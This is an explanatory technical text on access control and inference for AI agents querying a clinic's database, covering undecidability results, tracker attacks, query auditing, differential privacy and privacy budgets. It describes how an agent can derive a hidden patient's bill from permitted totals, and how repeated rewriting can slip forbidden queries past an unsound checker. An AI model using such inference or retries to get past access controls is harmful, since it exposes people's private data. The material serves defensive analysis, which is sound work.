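Many individual cases are still easy. A program that only prints one word clearly stops, and if a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm that. But no algorithm can recognise every program that never stops.

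### A proof for database queries

Suppose an outside agent may see none of the clinic's data, so its policy grants no views. The agent sends a query of this form:

```
SELECT bill FROM Patients
WHERE id = 3 AND (a condition on other tables)
```

The query returns Cho's bill if the condition holds, and nothing otherwise. The condition can be any statement of first-order logic that does not use the Patients table. First-order logic combines AND, OR and NOT with "there is a row" and "for every row", all of which SQL can express.

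This query is harmless if no possible database satisfies the condition, and only then. The proof has two halves:

1. If no database satisfies the condition, the query returns an empty answer on every database. An answer that never varies reveals nothing.
2. If some database satisfies the condition, copy its other tables into two imaginary clinics. Cho owes 400 in one and 4,000 in the other. The condition holds in both, because it does not depend on the Patients table, so the query returns 400 in one clinic and 4,000 in the other. The agent may see nothing in either clinic, so the two look the same to it, and a semantic check must refuse the query.

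A checker that was right about every query of this form could therefore determine whether some database satisfies a given first-order condition. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that this problem is undecidable for finite databases, and all real databases are finite, so no such checker exists. Guarnieri's proof about optimal algorithms used the same problem.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. The rows of a table can record the contents of a program's memory at each step. A first-order condition can require the first step to match the program's starting point, each later step to follow from the one before, and the program to stop at the last step. A finite table can satisfy this condition exactly when the program eventually stops. To decide whether the query for Cho's bill is harmless, a checker would therefore have to decide whether the program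 stops.

A checker could eventually find every leak of this kind by testing the condition on every finite database in order of size. But if the query is harmless, the search never ends. The checker can't safely stop early and approve the query either, because the condition might require some table to have more than a million rows, and a search through smaller databases would miss the leak.

Every real database has a maximum size. With a fixed limit on rows and values, the problem becomes decidable, because a checker could in principle try every possibility. But six bills, each a whole number below 1,024, allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion, before the checker considers any other column.

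### How the difficulty grows with the query language

The proof above needs conditions that combine NOT with "there is a row" or "for every row". Many everyday queries are simpler. A conjunctive query selects rows, matches them between tables and returns some columns. It can combine conditions with AND, but it can't use OR, NOT or any comparison other than "equals".

The first of two such queries is contained in the second if, on every database, every row in the first query's answer also appears in the second's. Two queries are equivalent if each is contained in the other, so a checker that looks for an equivalent query written with the permitted views needs a test for containment. In 1977, Chandra and Merlin found a test that turns the first query into a small database and runs the second query on it.

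Take the patients who see both Dr Rao and Dr Lee, and the patients who see any doctor. The first query becomes an Appointments table with two rows, in which x stands for an unknown patient:

| doctor | patient |
|---|---|
| Rao | x |
| Lee | x |

The second query returns x from this table, so containment holds. In the other direction, the table has a single row with an unknown doctor. A search for patients of both Rao and Lee finds nothing in it, so the table is a counterexample and containment fails.

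Chandra and Merlin proved that containment of conjunctive queries is NP-complete. A computer can quickly verify a proposed match between two queries, but no known algorithm can always find a match quickly whenever one exists. The difficulty depends on the size of the queries, not of the database, and a query that matches three or four tables is usually easy to check.

*Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) summarises known results on how containment gets harder to check as queries gain features. Allowing "not equal" conditions moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems that ask whether, for every choice of one thing, there is a suitable choice of another. Allowing tests for missing rows has the same effect if tables have a limited number of columns. Without that limit,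 the worst cases take at least exponential time.

Zhang and Mendelzon proved that conditional containment, which considers only databases where the views have their current contents, is also complete for the second level. Their method adds facts to a query, which can split it into exponentially many alternatives, and the checker has to find a match for each. The result assumes that the view definitions stay fixed while the queries and the views' contents grow, which fits a clinic that rarely changes its policy.

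The table lists the results by question and query language. "Counting repeats" means that the number of times each row appears in an answer matters.

| Question | Query language | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | conjunctive | NP-complete |
| Containment | conjunctive with "not equal" | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Conditional containment | conjunctive | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
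| Containment, counting repeats | conjunctive | open |
| Containment, counting repeats | conjunctive with "not equal", or with OR | undecidable |
| Determinacy | conjunctive | undecidable |
| Containment or determinacy | full first-order logic | undecidable |

### Repeated rows

SQL keeps repeated rows unless the query contains the word DISTINCT. Suppose one query lists the patient in each appointment, and another matches every appointment with every appointment of the same patient and lists the patient for each match. The two answers are identical if repeats are removed, but otherwise a patient with three appointments appears three times in the first answer and nine times in the second.

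To compare these queries, a checker has to show that n is at most n² for every whole number n. Longer queries lead to polynomials with several unknowns, and no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether it has a whole-number solution. This result settled Hilbert's tenth problem, and researchers used it to prove that containment with repeats is undecidable for queries with OR or "not equal".

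In 1993, Chaudhuri and Vardi drew attention to a problem that is still open: whether an algorithm can always decide containment for plain conjunctive queries under bag semantics. *Bag Semantics Conjunctive Query Containment. Four Small Steps Towards Undecidability* (Marcinkowski and Orda, 2025) proves that several slightly more general problems are undecidable. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) shows that containment is decidable when the first query is restricted and the second is any conjunctive query, by reducing it to a comparison of polynomials that an algorithm can always settle. Badia and colleagues listed the general problem as open in October 2026, and no proof seems to have settled it since. *Time to Move on* (2026) predicts that any algorithm for it would probably be completely impractical.

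The open problem is less of an obstacle for access control because a checker that compares a query with a proposed rewriting must test whether the two are equivalent, which is easier. When repeated rows count, two conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they are the same apart from variable names and the order of their conditions. But the checker must also find the rewriting. Zhang and Mendelzon left conditional validity with repeated rows to future work, although they considered it necessary for applying their results to SQL.

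### Why determinacy is undecidable

Views determine a query if they fix its answer, a property called determinacy. *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (Gogacz and Marcinkowski, 2015) proves that no algorithm can decide determinacy for conjunctive queries and views. Researchers had studied the question since 1985, and the paper describes a history of "errors and confusion". A 2005 paper argued that whenever views determine a conjunctive query, the query has a conjunctive rewriting. This would have made determinacy decidable, because an algorithm for finding such rewritings already existed. Two years later, the 2005 paper's authors and a colleague published a counterexample.

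Their proof uses a procedure called the chase, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the clinic also records prescriptions and drug warnings, and grants two views:

- View 1 lists the patients who have an appointment and a prescription.
- View 2 lists the patients who have a prescription for a drug with a warning.

The query asks for patients who have both an appointment and a prescription for a drug with a warning. To test whether the views determine it, suppose that a green database and a red one have matching views, and that Ana is in the green answer. She is then in both green views, and so in both red views. Being in red View 1 means that the red database contains an appointment for her, and being in red View 2 means that it contains a prescription for her for a drug with a warning, so she is in the red answer too. The same argument works for any patient and with the colours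 swapped, so the views determine the query.

The chase took only two steps here. With other views, the rows added to the red database can create new entries in its views. The green database then needs new rows to match, which may require more red rows, and so on. If the views determine the query, the required red answer appears after a finite number of steps, but otherwise the chase may run for ever.

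Gogacz and Marcinkowski built views for which the chase simulates a set of rules for rewriting strings of letters. The red answer appears only if the rules can turn one particular string into another. No algorithm can decide this for every set of rules, so none can decide determinacy in every case.

The 2015 proof allows infinite databases, and the same two researchers extended the result to finite ones in 2016. A checker can run two searches side by side. The chase can confirm that the views determine a query on all databases, including infinite ones, and a search through finite databases can find a counterexample if a finite one exists. If one of the two always succeeded, the checker could decide every case. Since no checker can, both searches must fail on some queries, which the views determine on every finite database but not on every infinite one. A checker that approves a query only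 after a successful chase is still sound for real databases, but it will never approve these queries.

Real agents are unlikely to send the queries used in these proofs. Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2019), in *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy*, write that these queries hardly resemble anything practical. But the same paper proves that determinacy is also undecidable for much plainer queries that follow chains of two-column tables, such as from doctor to patient to drug, if each view and query may offer a choice between several chains. Determinacy is decidable if every view and query follows a single chain.

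### Cases that a checker can decide

Four of Blockaid's designers later looked for a decidable case closer to access control. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) allows views that select rows from a single table and show some of their columns. The query may join several tables but may use each one only once.

Their test considers any combination of rows that would produce an answer. For each row in it, some view must include that row and show enough of it that replacing it with any other row that looks identical in the view would not change the answer. An SMT solver can run the test if the conditions in the query and the views belong to a logic that solvers can fully decide.

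The front desk's permission to see every patient's id, name, ward and age is a view of this kind. A query for the names of patients over 50 passes, because changing a patient's other values would not change the answer. A query for the names of patients who owe more than 800 fails, because changing Ben's bill to 400 would remove him from the answer while leaving those four values the same.

Dr Rao's view of patients falls outside this case because it also uses the Appointments table, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real views often combine tables. Their theorem also does not account for constraints such as unique ids. Suppose one view shows ids and names and another shows ids and bills. The test would refuse a query for names with bills, which is safe but unnecessary because anyone could match the two views by id.

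Determinacy for conjunctive queries is also decidable if every view has only one column. *Logical Queries over Views* (Bailey, Dong and To, 2008) proves a similar result for the problem behind Trakhtenbrot's theorem. An algorithm can decide whether any database satisfies a first-order condition if the condition refers only to one-column conjunctive views. With two-column views, the problem is undecidable again. Most policies need more than one column, since even pairing names with bills takes two.

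Giving the checker the current contents of the views also makes the problem decidable. Gogacz and Marcinkowski note that this is easy to prove for determinacy of conjunctive queries. Blockaid relies on the trace instead. When the trace is empty, its test is the same as determinacy, so it can't avoid undecidability and needs a time limit.

Counting repeats changes which queries the views determine. Suppose the views keep repeats and Ana appears twice in each. If she has one appointment and two prescriptions with one warning each, the query lists her twice. If she has two appointments and one prescription with two warnings, the query lists her four times, so the views no longer determine the answer. The example of Ana's prescriptions is adapted from *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case* (Kwiecień, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2021).

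Kwiecień and colleagues proved that determinacy with repeats is decidable for conjunctive queries that return only the number of matches and no columns. It is undecidable for queries that add several such counts. They left open the case of conjunctive queries that return columns, which includes most of the simple lookups an agent would make.

### When permissions can change

All these results assume a fixed policy. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied what happens when users can change permissions. They described a system's permissions as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. For example, one command might let a file's owner share it:

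```
share(owner, friend, file):
    if "own" is in cell (owner, file)
    then add "read" to cell (friend, file)
```

Other commands can remove rights, or create and delete users, programs and files. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some sequence of commands could give a particular right to someone who should not have it. In their proof, the matrix serves as the memory of a simple computer, each command carries out one step of its program, and that right appears only if the program stops. Commands that create new objects let the memory grow without limit.

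A checker can decide every case if no command can create anything, or if each command makes only one elementary change. The second restriction is impractical for most systems, because a command could not both create a file and record its owner.

An agent that can start other agents and pass rights to them has commands much like these. A company could avoid the general problem with a simple rule, such as letting a new agent receive rights only from its parent, and only rights the parent already has. A right could then spread only from an agent that holds it to that agent's descendants, which is easy to check.

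### Programs that an agent writes

Some agents write programs and run them, and a company might want to check a program before it runs. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide a question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for every program. Questions about a program's text are unaffected. A checker can always tell whether a program contains the word `bill`, but not whether it will ever print one. Suppose an agent with access to the bill writes this:

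```
run program P with its output hidden
print Cho's bill
```

The bill appears only if P stops, so a checker that could always predict whether it would appear could solve the halting problem.

Blockaid avoids this problem because it checks each query when the program sends it, and its guarantee holds whatever the code does. But it also blocks some harmless programs. For example, it would refuse a query for Cho's bill even if the program would reveal nothing because it deletes the bill without using it.

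### Refusing when unsure

Undecidability rules out a checker that always gives a verdict and is always right. A sound checker can avoid the problem by refusing any query it cannot prove harmless. The simplest sound checker refuses everything, so sound checkers should be judged by how many harmless queries they refuse.

If a problem is undecidable, a sound checker that always gives a verdict must wrongly refuse infinitely many harmless queries. If it wrongly refused only a thousand, somebody could add those to a list of exceptions and get a checker that was always right, which is impossible. But any sound checker can be improved in the same way, by adding exceptions for harmless queries that it used to refuse.

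The theory can't predict how often an agent will run into these refusals. Blockaid and FactGate each support only part of SQL, and for now this probably causes more refusals of harmless queries than undecidability does.

A developer can build a sound checker in two main ways. The first is to accept only a restricted query language, such as the one in the 2024 result, for which the checker can decide every case. The agent then has to do without other queries or use fixed procedures that people have reviewed. The second is to accept more of SQL and refuse any query that the solver can't settle within a set limit. If the limit is in seconds, the same query might pass or fail depending on how busy the computer is. A limit on the number of solver steps would be more consistent.

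The clinic could combine the two for the front desk's agent, using the exact test on simple queries and sending the rest to a solver with a limit.

An agent that gets a refusal will often rewrite the query and try again. If the checker is sound, this is safe, because any version that passes discloses only what the policy permits. Rewriting can also get a harmless query approved, since Blockaid sometimes refuses one version of it and allows another.

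If the checker is not sound, an agent can find its mistakes by trying repeatedly. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one in every hundred versions of a forbidden query, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that tries a hundred versions then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This can happen without an attacker, because the agent may treat a refusal as an error to fix. A language model used as the permission checker carries this risk, so its average error rate understates the danger from an agent that keeps trying.

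## What can be worked out from permitted totals and averages?

An AI agent can often work out one person's record from totals and averages, even when the policy permits every answer it receives. Researchers call this an inference attack, and it needs only simple arithmetic. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that harmless-looking statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them, and that a user who combines enough statistics can recover something sensitive. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to prevent this by restricting which groups can be queried, keeping a record of past answers and adding random errors.

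### Two ways to find Cho's bill

Suppose the clinic extends its policy for Dr Rao's agent. As well as the rows of Rao's patients, the agent may now have the total bill of any group of three or more patients, and the number of patients in the group. The clinic assumes that a total of three bills hides each of them. But an agent that knows Cho is on the East ward can still subtract Ana's and Ben's bills from the ward's total, as it could when the policy released ward totals. It can also find Cho's bill from totals alone, for groups of six and five patients:

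```
Everyone                        3,000
Everyone except Cho           − 2,600
Cho                               400
```

The theorem about series of queries doesn't protect Cho's bill, because the policy permits the answers that reveal it. A checker that could test exactly whether permitted data determine an answer would approve a direct request for the bill. The same is true for all the other patients, so the clinic has unintentionally released all six bills.

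To prevent this, the clinic's policy has to state what the agent must not find out, as well as what it may know. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) describes the problem using two sets of facts. One contains what the user knows and grows with every answer, and the other contains what the user must never know. An attack succeeds when the two sets overlap.

Limiting people to a short list of approved totals may be no safer than letting them choose which totals to request. In an example from Dobkin and colleagues, a database holds the gifts of nine donors to political parties and answers only 12 questions. Each answer is the total given by three donors who share an industry, a political leaning, a region or a level of favour with the government. Anyone who solves the 12 equations learns what every donor gave.

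### Minimum group sizes

The clinic's rule of three sets a minimum group size, which the agent gets around by subtracting one large group's total from another's. A stricter rule also refuses groups that leave out too few people. If a database has n people and the minimum is k, the stricter rule allows only groups of k to n − k people. But this seldom helps much, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* in 1979.

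Their example is a college with 12 employees and a minimum group size of two, so the database gives totals only for groups of two to ten. The questioner wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor. A group containing only Dodd is too small to query. But the five women together earn $90,000, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. The group of four is called an individual tracker because it lets the questioner isolate one target, and each target needs its own tracker.

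A general tracker is a single group, T, that works for any target. It can be any group of between 2k and n − 2k people. To get a forbidden total for a group C, the questioner adds T to C, then separately adds everyone outside T to C. The two enlarged groups count each member of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the whole database once leaves C:

```
q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

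Dodd and all men             $119,000
Dodd and all women          + $90,000
All men                    − $104,000
All women                   − $90,000
Dodd                          $15,000
```

The seven men are the tracker here. They would work equally well for any other group that the database refused to total.

No general tracker exists if k is more than a quarter of n, but a pair of groups called a double tracker can work until k reaches a third of n. Denning and colleagues also proved that a database of at least 4k people has a general tracker if their records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinct classes, a condition most databases easily meet. In one medical database, Schlorer found that ten characteristics were enough to single out 98% of the records. He also calculated that, if all values in a category are equally common, often more than 99% of possible groups are trackers, so a user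 could probably find one by guessing.

A minimum high enough to rule out trackers would also refuse most useful statistics, and even then some individual trackers would usually remain.

### Limits on overlap

Trackers compare groups that share many of their members, so another defence is to limit how many people any two groups may have in common. Dobkin and colleagues analysed a database that gives totals for groups of exactly k people, where no two groups share more than r. If the user already knows l of the values, they proved that finding another takes at least this many queries:

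```
1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r
```

To work out one person's value from totals, a user has to cancel out every other unknown value, so each of those must appear in at least two totals. If any two groups can share at most r members, each new total can repeat at most r members of the first group. With groups of 100, an overlap of at most 10 and no prior knowledge, the user needs at least 11 queries. Under these assumptions, a database that stopped answering after ten queries would be safe.

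The number of queries that is enough for an attack is not much larger. Suppose the clinic admits a seventh patient, Hal, with a bill of 600, and allows only groups of three that share at most one patient. An agent that knows none of the bills can arrange everyone except Cho in a grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Ana | Ben | Dia | 1,800 |
| Row 2 | Eli | Fay | Hal | 1,400 |
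| Column total, with Cho added | 900 | 1,800 | 1,700 | |

The agent asks for the total of each of the two rows, then for the total of each of the three columns with Cho's bill added. The row totals add up to 3,200, which includes every bill except Cho's once. The column totals add up to 4,400, which includes those same bills once and Cho's three times. The difference of 1,200 is three times Cho's bill, so Cho's bill is 400.

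Dobkin and colleagues proved that, with groups of k people, 2k − 1 queries are enough for this attack in a database of at least k² − k + 1 people. With groups of 100, an agent could do it with 199 queries if the database held at least 9,901 people. The researchers found similar attacks on medians, so replacing totals with medians would not protect the clinic either.

An overlap limit does not stop Rao's agent from using the bills it is already allowed to read. The agent needs only one total, for the East ward, so there are no two groups to compare. The limit also blocks ordinary requests. After giving the total for the whole clinic, the database could not give the total for either ward, because every patient on a ward is also counted in the clinic total.

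### Auditing past answers

An auditor keeps a record of all earlier answers and refuses a new query if its answer would combine with them to reveal a secret. Francis Chin and Gultekin Özsoyoğlu proposed one for totals in 1982, called Audit Expert. It treats each total as an equation, with a 1 for every patient in the group and a 0 for everyone else:

| Group | Ana | Ben | Cho | Dia | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
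| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone except Cho | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If adding and subtracting multiples of the rows can leave a 1 for one patient and 0 for the rest, the agent can work out that patient's bill from the totals. An auditor can test for this with the usual method for solving linear equations. With this test, the auditor would give the agent the total for everyone and then refuse the total without Cho. The test would also stop the trackers and the grid. To stop the agent from subtracting Ana's and Ben's bills from the East ward total, the auditor has to count any bills the agent may read as answers already given.

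The first totals that somebody requests determine which later ones the auditor must refuse, so a pointless request can block a useful one. The auditor's record also grows. According to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, Audit Expert as first designed suited only small databases, but a static version is efficient enough for large ones.

Yes-or-no data are harder to audit. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example that fits the clinic. Suppose an agent asks how many patients in various groups have overdue bills, and gets these answers:

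- One of Ana, Ben and Cho is overdue.
- One of Ben and Dia is overdue.
- One of Ana and Dia is overdue.

Ana and Ben must have the same status, because each is the opposite of Dia. They cannot both be overdue, since the first group contains only one overdue patient. So neither is overdue, and Cho and Dia both are. An auditor that only solved linear equations would miss this, because the equations also have fractional solutions, such as a quarter each for Ana and Ben.

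In 2000, Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that auditing such counts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also gave a simpler rule that is safe but refuses some harmless queries. The counts reveal nobody's status if the auditor can match every patient with another who has the opposite status and belongs to the same groups, because swapping their statuses would leave every count unchanged.

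### What a refusal can reveal

The matching rule depends on who is overdue, and an auditor that looks at the hidden data before deciding whether to answer can reveal that data by refusing. Shmatikov credits Kobbi Nissim with a small example. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each owe 500. An agent that knows none of their bills asks for the total, gets 1,500, and then asks for the largest bill.

The largest bill is 500. Giving that answer would reveal all three bills, because three bills of at most 500 can add up to 1,500 only if each is exactly 500. So the auditor refuses. But the auditor would have answered if the largest bill had been, say, 900, since the agent could not have told whose it was. The agent can conclude from the refusal that each patient owes 500.

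Kenthapadi notes in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that earlier work had overlooked what refusals can reveal, and that an attacker could use some of the auditors proposed there to learn the data of a large fraction of the people in a database. In 2005, Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing as a solution. A simulatable auditor uses only the new query and the earlier queries and answers to decide whether to refuse. The agent has the same information, so it could predict every refusal and learns nothing from being refused.

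In the example, a simulatable auditor considers every set of three bills that adds up to 1,500. If each bill were 500, giving the largest bill after the total would reveal all three. The auditor therefore refuses to give the largest bill after the total, whatever the patients actually owe. This refusal is unnecessary for the East ward's actual bills of 200, 900 and 400.

Blockaid's refusals are harmless for the same reason. So are those of the linear test for totals, which uses only the membership of each group. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditor whose refusals also reveal nothing and which handles mixtures of totals, maximums, minimums and deviations.

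The auditors described so far are meant to prevent an agent from learning an exact value, so their rules would still allow it to work out that Cho owed between 399 and 401. Kenthapadi's thesis therefore also defines a partial form of disclosure, based on probabilities, and gives simulatable auditors to prevent it.

### How much noise is enough

A database could instead add a small error, called noise, to every answer. If each of the clinic's totals might be off by a few hundred, subtracting one from another would no longer give Cho's bill. But an agent can ask about many overlapping groups and combine the answers to reduce the error.

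Irit Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 how far this can go. In their setting, each of n people has a secret yes or no, such as whether a bill is overdue. The user can ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes, and every answer is wrong by at most E. They showed that a user with the answers for all possible groups can reconstruct the secrets of all but 4E people, however the database chose its errors. The argument is short:

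1. The user searches for any list of yeses and noes that fits every answer to within E. The true list fits, so the search finds at least one.
2. Take the people who are yes on the list the user found but no in reality. For this group, the count on each list is within E of the same answer, so the two counts differ by at most 2E. That difference is the size of the group.
3. The same is true of people who are no on the user's list but yes in reality. The user is therefore wrong about at most 4E people in total.

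If the clinic had 10,000 patients and its counts were never wrong by more than 10, the user would misjudge at most 40 patients. No one could collect the answers for every group, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack. For n patients, the user asks about roughly n(log n)² random groups and solves the resulting inequalities by linear programming. This recovers almost everyone's secret if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n.

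The square root of 10,000 is 100. The theorem describes what happens as databases grow and gives no exact threshold for a database of this size, but errors of 10 would look risky. A clinic that wants smaller errors has to limit the number of questions.

### Differential privacy

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published a definition that connects the amount of noise to the number of questions. It is called differential privacy. Let M be a method that gives randomised answers, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if this holds for every set S of possible answers:

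```
Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]
```

*Auditing Private Prediction* explains that when ε is small, nobody can confidently tell from the output which of the two databases M used. With ε = 0.1, changing Cho's record can make any answer at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 0, the answers would not depend on anyone's record, so they would be useless. Differential privacy therefore lets each record have a small effect on the answers, whereas a semantic check allows hidden data no effect.

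A common way to meet the definition is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The average size of the noise is the largest change one record could make to the answer, divided by ε. One record can change a count by at most 1. For totals, the clinic could treat any bill above 1,000 as 1,000, so that one record can change the total by at most 1,000.

Every new answer uses up some privacy. If one query has a privacy loss of ε₁ and the next has ε₂, a change in Cho's record can make a particular pair of answers at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ times as likely, which equals e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The losses therefore add up, even when the agent chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers:

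```
total loss = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ
```

The clinic can set a maximum total loss, known as a privacy budget, and give no new answers once the agent has used it up. Suppose the budget is 1 and a larger clinic has 10,000 patients whose bills total 5,000,000. The table shows the average error if the agent divides the budget equally among its queries.

| Number of totals | ε for each | Average error | Error as a share of 5,000,000 |
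|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20% |

Ten totals are still accurate enough for most purposes, but a thousand are not. Differential privacy is of little use for groups as small as the original clinic, where there are six patients, the true total is 3,000, and even a single answer would be off by 1,000 on average.

If the database draws new noise each time a question is repeated, it has to count every repeat against the privacy budget. Otherwise, an agent could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the error to about a tenth. Alternatively, the database can store its first noisy answer and return it again without using more of the budget.

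Adding up the losses overstates the risk when there are many queries. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a tighter bound in 2010, for systems that accept a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 queries with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total loss of 10. If the clinic accepts a one-in-a-million probability of failure, the tighter bound is about 1.8.

### Privacy budgets for agents

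An agent can use up a privacy budget much faster than a person can. In the runs that Liu and colleagues recorded, more than half of an agent's queries only explored what the tables contained. If every query used the same amount of the budget, most of it would be gone before the agent reached the user's question. The clinic could avoid part of this use by describing the columns in the agent's prompt, since column names reveal nothing about patients. Providing sample values would still use some of the budget.

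Agents also often rewrite their queries. A system that recognised two versions as equivalent could return its stored answer, but no algorithm can recognise every equivalent pair. When the system missed one, it would count both versions against the agent's limit, which is wasteful but safe.

Separate budgets offer little protection if agents share what they learn. If 50 doctors' agents each had a budget of 1 for the same patients and pooled their answers, their combined privacy loss could reach 50, a limit so high that it guarantees almost no privacy. The agents would need to share one budget, but then a single busy agent could use it up for the rest. Renewing the budget every month would let the total loss keep growing, because losses from earlier months still count.

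An agent can use less of its privacy budget by calculating new values from noisy answers it already has, because this reveals nothing more about the data. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with three kinds of noise. With an average total budget of 1.25, adding noise to every value gave the wrong risk class in 6.2% to 10.2% of cases, depending on the kind of noise. Adding noise only to the root values, from which the others are calculated, reduced this to between 2.8% and 4.6%. With an average budget of 31.25, every method was wrong less than 1% of the time, but a budget that large gives a very weak privacy guarantee.

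An agent can also reduce privacy loss by asking for no more accuracy than its task needs. An agent checking whether the average bill is above 450 can accept more noise if the true average is 700 than if it is 451. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, cites earlier work that sets the privacy loss according to the accuracy a user needs.

### Tasks that need exact figures

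Some tasks need exact figures, without added noise. An agent that prepares Ben's invoice needs the figure 900, which it can read directly because Ben is one of Rao's patients. The harder case is an agent that needs exact totals for patients whose bills it may not see, for example to balance the clinic's accounts.

FactGate, originally called SessionBound, gives exact answers and limits how much an agent can collect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviewed 89 sources, names limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in controlling what agents may do. FactGate is an attempt to supply one. As Wu describes it, each task has three budgets:

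- **Results** counts the distinct values that the agent receives.
- **Dependencies** counts the stored facts that the answers draw on. A total of six bills is one result but uses all six bills, so an agent cannot hide a large read behind a single number.
- **Outcomes** counts the distinct conditions and queries that the agent has tried, including those with empty answers.

Facts that the agent has already obtained do not count again toward its limits. In Wu's example, a query for the ids and amounts of three rows uses 6 results, 12 dependencies and 2 outcomes. If the agent then asks for the ids and the amounts separately, those queries add only two outcomes. The agent therefore gains nothing by splitting a query into parts or passing it to a subtask.

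But the same rule means that FactGate counts little when an agent subtracts one total from another. Once the agent has the total for everyone, the total without Cho draws on no new bills. FactGate would count only the new result, the new condition and the ids it checked, and the agent would have Cho's bill.

The outcome budget limits an agent that searches for a number with yes-or-no questions. Each new question uses two units, one for its condition and one for the query and its result, so the default budget of 128 allows 64 questions. In a test where the data's owner set much smaller budgets, an attacker recovered only 4 or 6 bits. Six bits would narrow a bill below 1,024 to 16 possible amounts.

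FactGate's refusals can also leak information, because it runs a query before deciding whether to release the result. A refusal reveals that the answer needed more new facts than the remaining budgets allowed, which can depend on hidden data. Wu states that FactGate is not a simulatable auditor. By default, each task can have up to 128 refusals, and a task with nine delegated subtasks could have 1,280 in total, although a person has to approve each subtask. FactGate also reports how much budget each successful answer used, which shows how much the answer overlapped with earlier ones.

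A second approved task on the same data also starts with a new record, so two tasks can collect twice as much as one. Wu names DProvDB as the system closest in form to FactGate. DProvDB keeps a lasting budget for each analyst, but measures differential privacy loss. This does limit inference, but it makes the answers noisy.

For exact totals, an older suggestion from Denning and colleagues may be more practical. The database divides people into fixed blocks and gives totals only for whole blocks, so a user can isolate a block but never one person in it. To decide whether a block is large enough, the clinic would have to count only the patients whose bills the agent cannot read. The East ward would be too small for Rao's agent, since only Cho's bill is hidden.

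If the whole clinic were one block, Rao's agent could subtract the 1,800 that Rao's patients owe from the clinic's total of 3,000 and learn that Cho, Eli and Fay owe 1,200 together. It could not work out Cho's bill from that alone, but if the agent of another doctor who treats Eli and Fay shared their bills of 300 and 500, Rao's agent could subtract those too and learn that Cho owes 400.

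## What can an agent infer by combining sources?

An AI agent can infer a protected fact by combining pieces of information that are each harmless alone. The pieces may come from several tables, from other tools such as email and web search, or from what the model learned in training. In a famous case, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, by matching a medical dataset without names to his city's voter list. *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange* (Miklau and Suciu, 2006) explains that both lists gave postcodes, birth dates and sexes, and that Weld was the only person with his combination of the three.

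The clinic could make a similar mistake with its own data. Suppose it adds a Diagnoses table, in which each row has a patient's name, ward and diagnosis. It gives a researcher's agent two views, one of names with wards and one of wards with diagnoses. It wants to keep secret which patient has which diagnosis. The agent sees this:

| Ward | Patients (first view) | Diagnoses (second view) |
|---|---|---|
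| East | Ana, Ben, Cho | asthma, diabetes |
| West | Dia, Eli, Fay | diabetes |

Diabetes is the only diagnosis on the West ward, so Dia, Eli and Fay must all have it. On the East ward, Cho may have asthma, diabetes or both. The agent can't be certain of either, but it now has good reason to think each is more likely for Cho than for a stranger. As with the totals, a semantic check allows these inferences because the policy grants both views, so the clinic has to state what must stay secret and test whether the policy reveals it.

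### Secrets that become certain

Chirkova and Yu, in *Detecting Information Leakage in Database Access Control With Help from Data Exchange*, give a test for the first kind. It takes the views, the rows they currently contain, any rules that hold in the database, and a "secret query" whose answers nobody should learn. It returns every answer to the secret query that someone with those views could prove. It can also combine several users' views to find what they could learn by colluding.

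For the West ward, the test starts with the rows that the two views show must exist, and puts a question mark where a value is missing:

| name | ward | diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Dia | West | ? |
| Eli | West | ? |
| Fay | West | ? |
| ? | West | diabetes |

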